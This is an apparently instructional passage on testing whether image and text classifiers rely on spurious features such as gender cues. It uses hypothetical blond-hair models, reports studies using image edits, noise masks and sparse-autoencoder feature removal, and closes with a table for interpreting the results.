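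| Blond person | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-haired woman | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Short-haired woman | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Long-haired man | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Short-haired man | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

If nearly all the blond women in a collection have long hair and nearly all the blond men have short hair, models B and C show the same gap between women and men. Comparing only short-haired people distinguishes the models, because model B is right about the women and wrong about the men, while model C is wrong about both.

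Sorting CelebA's photographs by hair length could leave very small groups. If 20 of the 180 men had long hair, the standard error of their accuracy could be as high as 11 percentage points. Also matching the groups on age, lighting and pose would soon leave no men to compare. Editing a photograph avoids this problem because everything the tester doesn't edit stays the same.

### Changing one attribute at a time

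Editing the image is the most direct test of whether a classifier relies on a feature, and the spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues is one example. The next table shows the three models' outputs for four versions of a photograph of a short-haired blond man.

| Edit | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Darken the hair | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lengthen the hair | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
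| Give the face cues typical of women | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.12 |

Lengthening the hair raises model C's output from 0.05 to 0.88 and leaves model A's at 0.88. IG gave these two models identical scores for the long-haired blond woman, so the hair edit distinguishes them where the attribution map did not. The face edit raises model B's output by 0.83 and model A's by only 0.07.

The choice of photograph also affects how far the output falls. Darkening this man's hair lowers model B's output by only 0.07, partly because the output was already near 0. The tester can avoid this problem by reporting the logit instead, which falls by 5 for model A, 1 for model B and 0 for model C.

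Some edits are easy to confine to one feature. Changing the colour of the pixels inside a hair mask leaves the face as it was, although pale eyebrows under dark hair may be rare in the network's training images. Pasting a beard or lipstick onto a face is also fairly well controlled. Hair length and the overall appearance of gender are harder to change in isolation, and usually require an image generator that follows written instructions.

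Such a generator may change several attributes at once. When a tester requests long hair for a man, the generator may also remove his stubble and soften his jaw, because long hair and these features go together in its training photographs. Suppose it lengthens the hair and moves the face cues halfway towards those typical of women (*f* = 0.5). Model B's output then rises from 0.12 to 0.62. A tester who noticed only the hair would wrongly conclude that model B relies on hair length, which it does not use.

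Copying the original face back into the edited picture removes most of this error but leaves a visible seam. Another useful check is an edit that should not affect the output, such as changing the colour of a shirt. If the output changes nearly as much as it did for the hair, the network may be responding to the redrawing itself.

### Gradual edits

Penzel and Denzler (2026), in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, replace the single edit with a series of small steps. They use diffusion models, which produce a picture by removing noise in many rounds. In each round, the program estimates the noise once with the instruction and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

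estimate = *e*(no instruction) + *s* × (*e*(instruction) − *e*(no instruction))

Raising the guidance scale *s* makes the picture follow the instruction more closely. One photograph of a light-furred dog thus becomes a series in which the fur gradually darkens. Penzel and Denzler run the classifier on every picture in the series and calculate the *expected property gradient magnitude*:

score = (1/*n*) × Σ_(*x*) |∂*F*(*I*_*x*)/∂*x*|

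Here *I*_*x* is the picture at step *x*, *F* is the classifier's output and *n* is the number of steps. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by one percentage point per step on average. Random fluctuations also produce a positive score, so the researchers shuffle the outputs among the steps 10,000 times and check whether the real order stands out from the shuffled ones.

Comparing only the first and last pictures could miss an effect that rises and then falls. In Penzel and Denzler's example, turning a young person's brown hair grey may raise the age a classifier predicts, but turning it fully white may lower the predicted age again, since young people dye their hair platinum blond.

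Gradual edits would also show how much lighter a man's hair has to be than a woman's before a model answers "blond". If *h* in model A can take any value between 0 and 1, the model starts to answer "blond" at *h* = 0.4 for a woman and at *h* = 0.6 for a man. Accuracy on the four original people could not show this difference. Penzel and Denzler did not try this comparison.

The method was also tested on three networks that tell cats from dogs. One was trained on an ordinary mixture of animals, one on only dark-furred cats and light-furred dogs, and one on only light-furred cats and dark-furred dogs. Darkening the fur in the picture of a light-furred dog changed the answers of both biased networks but not that of the unbiased one. The scores for this picture barely distinguish the three networks, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased ones and 0.0099 for the unbiased one. The average scores over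 all the test pictures of dark-furred cats are further apart, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the unbiased one.

Penzel and Denzler also compared how well their score and attribution maps predict whether an edit will change the network's answer. For each attribution method, they computed a map before and after the edit and used the mean squared difference between the two. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for some of their networks.

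| Network | Gradual edits | IG maps |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, unbiased | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Trained on dark cats and light dogs | 84.3% | 64.8% |
| Trained on light cats and dark dogs | 82.2% | 64.1% |
| ResNet18 for skin lesions | 95.5% | 78.6% |

The margin on the biased networks is large, but the comparison strongly favours the edits. Their score comes from the network's outputs for the edited pictures, and those outputs also determine whether the answer changes, so anyone who had them could check for a change directly. The researchers also chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy for each method. The result supports a narrower claim, that a change in an IG map is a poor substitute for observing the change in the output.

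In another experiment, they trained eight kinds of network on CelebA to tell young people from old ones. They then turned one young person's dark hair grey and repeated the test after each of 100 rounds of training. A DenseNet first trained to recognise objects in ImageNet changed its answer in 86 of 101 saved versions, compared with five for a DenseNet trained from scratch. Both networks classified the unedited photograph correctly after every round, so testing them on that photograph alone would not have revealed the difference.

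The same edit to a photograph of a second person had almost no effect in most of the networks. Penzel and Denzler suspect that this person's make-up, which correlates with the label "young" in CelebA, outweighed the hair. A single edited photograph, like a single attribution map, is therefore a poor guide to the classifier as a whole.

Their supplement also shows edits that failed. They told the program to darken or brighten the background and keep the fur unchanged. In one case the background stayed nearly the same and the animal changed, and in another the program replaced the animal. They relate these failures to a theorem that an image-editing program can learn perfectly which photographs are likely without learning which properties can vary independently. Hair and gender in celebrity photographs are a clear case where this could matter.

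Penzel and Denzler then tried a simple formula instead, which darkened the pixels near the edges of the pictures. Even this affected some of the animals, and the unbiased network mistook several dogs for cats. They conclude that people still need to inspect the edited pictures.

Pasting worked better in a test on photographs of skin lesions. Brightly coloured patches often appear beside harmless moles in such photographs, so a network may learn to treat a patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Penzel and Denzler pasted patches onto pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, and gradually made them less transparent. The four networks trained on pictures with patches scored between 0.0021 and 0.0053, compared with at most 0.0006 for the four trained without them.

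A small gap in accuracy needs confirmation because a gap of three points can evidently arise in a network that does not rely on the patches. Penzel and Denzler tested each of these eight networks on pictures without patches and on a set in which half the harmless moles had them. The networks trained with patches were 4 to 8 points more accurate on the second set. For the networks trained without patches, the difference ranged from −1.9 to +3.0 points, although pasting a patch barely affected their outputs.

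### Damaging one region

A cruder test, which needs no image generator, adds random noise to either the object in a photograph or its background and measures how far accuracy falls. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues used this test in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022), with masks for about 26,000 ImageNet pictures in ten classes. They ran 350,000 trials on each network, using seven strengths of noise and ten repetitions on about 5,000 test pictures.

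Networks differ in how well they cope with noise anywhere, so Moayeri and colleagues divided the difference in accuracy by the largest difference possible. If *a*_fg is the accuracy with noise in the foreground, *a*_bg the accuracy with noise in the background and *ā* their average, the *relative foreground sensitivity* is

RFS = (*a*_bg − *a*_fg) / (2 × min(*ā*, 1 − *ā*))

Relative sensitivity runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that damage to the object lowers accuracy more than damage to the background. The same formula could compare the effects of noise in the hair and noise in the face. Suppose a network is 70% accurate with noisy hair and 90% accurate with a noisy face. Its relative sensitivity to hair is 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5. Another network with accuracies of 40% and 60% has the same difference of 20 points but a sensitivity of only 0.2, because a much larger difference is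 possible when the average accuracy is 50%.

Among the groups of networks tested, ResNets trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes had the lowest foreground sensitivity. That ranking is now of historical interest, but the finding about maps is more relevant today. Moayeri and colleagues measured how much Grad-CAM maps overlapped the object and found similar averages for all the networks, although the noise test had revealed large differences between them. A tester who compared only the maps would have thought the networks used the background about equally.

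The noise test would understate reliance on hair colour and exaggerate reliance on the face, because random noise destroys fine detail but preserves much of the average colour. Moayeri and colleagues cut off values below 0 and above 1 after adding noise. At a standard deviation of 0.5, close to the middle of the range they used, a blond region with brightness 0.8 would then average 0.70, and a dark one with brightness 0.1 would average 0.25. A network could still tell blond from dark, while eyelashes and stubble would be hard to make out.

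Replacing the hair with a neutral colour removes this problem but brings back the question of what to put in the gap.

### Attributing the output to internal features

Gradients can also score quantities inside the network, some of which correspond to a property of the image instead of a location in it. Each layer represents the image as a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps represent several unrelated properties. The most common tool for finding such quantities is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite this list as a sum of a few *features* from a much larger dictionary. Many of these features respond to one recognisable property.

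If a hair-colour classifier had one feature for blond hair and another for long hair, the scores for these two features would distinguish model A from model C.

The best-known test of this idea on gender used text rather than images. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. They then applied a method called SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming).

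1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Read the texts that activate each of these features most strongly, and decide whether it has anything to do with the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If accuracy suffers, retrain the last layer on the original data.

For the first step, they could have switched off every feature in turn, but there are too many. They used an approximation based on IG:

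effect of removing *a* ≈ (0 − *a*) × (1/*N*) × Σ ∂*m*/∂*a*

Here *a* is the activity of the feature, *m* is a measure of the classifier's error, and the sum runs over *N* = 10 equally spaced points between 0 and *a*. This is the IG formula with an internal feature in place of a pixel value.

The first step left 67 features in Pythia-70M, a small language model, and Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column in the table shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% means the two were unrelated.

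| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% |
| 55 irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, last layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Removing the chosen features eliminated most of the connection with gender, while removing random ones had no effect. This is much stronger evidence than the scores alone, because the researchers changed the features and observed the result. With retraining, the classifier did about as well as one trained on balanced data, although its own training data included no male nurses or female professors. In Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, removal alone raised profession accuracy only from 67.7% to 76.0%, but retraining raised it to 95.0%.

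A later reanalysis cast doubt on how much of this required sparse autoencoders. Ten of the 55 features in Pythia came from the layer that represents individual words, before the model combines them. Removing only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, compared with 88.5% overall for removing all 55. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies before training a classifier worked even better, with 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, so a list of gendered words could be enough for this task.

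Marks has accepted the criticism. He says the experiment supports the claim that SHIFT works as intended, but that SHIFT does not beat simpler methods on this task. He also concedes that SHIFT may have succeeded here only because it amounts to deleting words, so it could fail wherever word deletion fails, and he sees only very weak evidence that it works more generally. SHIFT still has the advantage that a list of influential features may reveal a spurious feature nobody suspected, whereas a tester has to know about the feature before deleting its words.

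Photographs would be a harder and more informative test, because a face has no equivalent of the word "she" that a tester could delete. In the closest experiment on CelebA, Vitry and colleagues suppressed patterns in a network's late layers but did not use a sparse autoencoder.

Finding a gender feature in a network does not establish reliance either. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) studied whether the language model Gemma-2-9B can lose a stereotype without losing the ability to recognise gender. The model assigned a gender to names, where the association is real, and to professions, where it reflects a stereotype. They measured the stereotype by how far the answers for professions departed from an even split. They then removed features with high attribution scores in the names task. The stereotype weakened by 6%, and accuracy on names rose by 0.75%.

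The reduction is small, but it suggests that recognising gender and applying a stereotype depend partly on different features. An image classifier might likewise contain a feature for "woman" that contributes little to its predictions about hair. Removing features can also increase bias, as it did when Shan and Mueller removed features with high attribution scores in a task about the education that professions require. The tester therefore has to measure the output after each removal.

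Sparse autoencoders have other drawbacks. Marks and colleagues note that they take a lot of computation to train, that parts of the network remain unexplained, and that people may label the same feature differently. Penzel and Denzler add that people can't inspect an internal change the way they can inspect an edited photograph. If the network never learned a property, the tester has no feature to remove, but editing the photograph can still show that changing the property has no effect.

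### When the tests agree or conflict

A clean edit should count the most, because it changes the feature itself. Fixed-order insertion measures the effect of a whole region but uses unnatural pictures, while group accuracy compares natural pictures that differ in many ways at once. The map is the weakest evidence of the four. Agreement between a map and an insertion run is weaker evidence than agreement between an edit and group accuracy, because a faulty hair mask can distort the map's region sums and the insertion run in the same direction.

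The table gives the most likely interpretation of each combination for photographs of blond people. "Gap" means that accuracy is clearly lower on blond men than on blond women.

| Map favours | Fixed-order insertion: higher score | Group accuracy | Edits that change the output | Most likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Face first | Gap | Face | The classifier relies heavily on gender cues in the face, as model B does. |
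| Hair | Hair first | No gap | Hair colour | It relies mainly on hair colour. Weak reliance on the face remains possible. |
| Hair | Hair first | Gap | Hair length | It relies on hair length, as model C does. |
| Hair | Face first | Gap | Face | The map is misleading. Try another baseline. |
| Face | Hair first | No gap | Hair colour | The map has raised a false alarm. Compare it with maps of a network known to ignore gender. |
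| Face | Face first | No gap | Hair colour | The starting image may already look blond, or the network may handle partly hidden faces badly. |
| Hair | Hair first | Gap | Hair colour | Label errors, too few training examples or a property nobody edited may explain the gap. |
| Hair | Hair first | No gap | Hair colour, and face slightly | It relies on gender too weakly to change many answers. Test people with light brown hair. |
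| Hair | Hair first | No gap | Hair colour and hair length | The editor may have changed two attributes at once. Inspect the pictures and repeat the edit with the original face and hair colour restored. |
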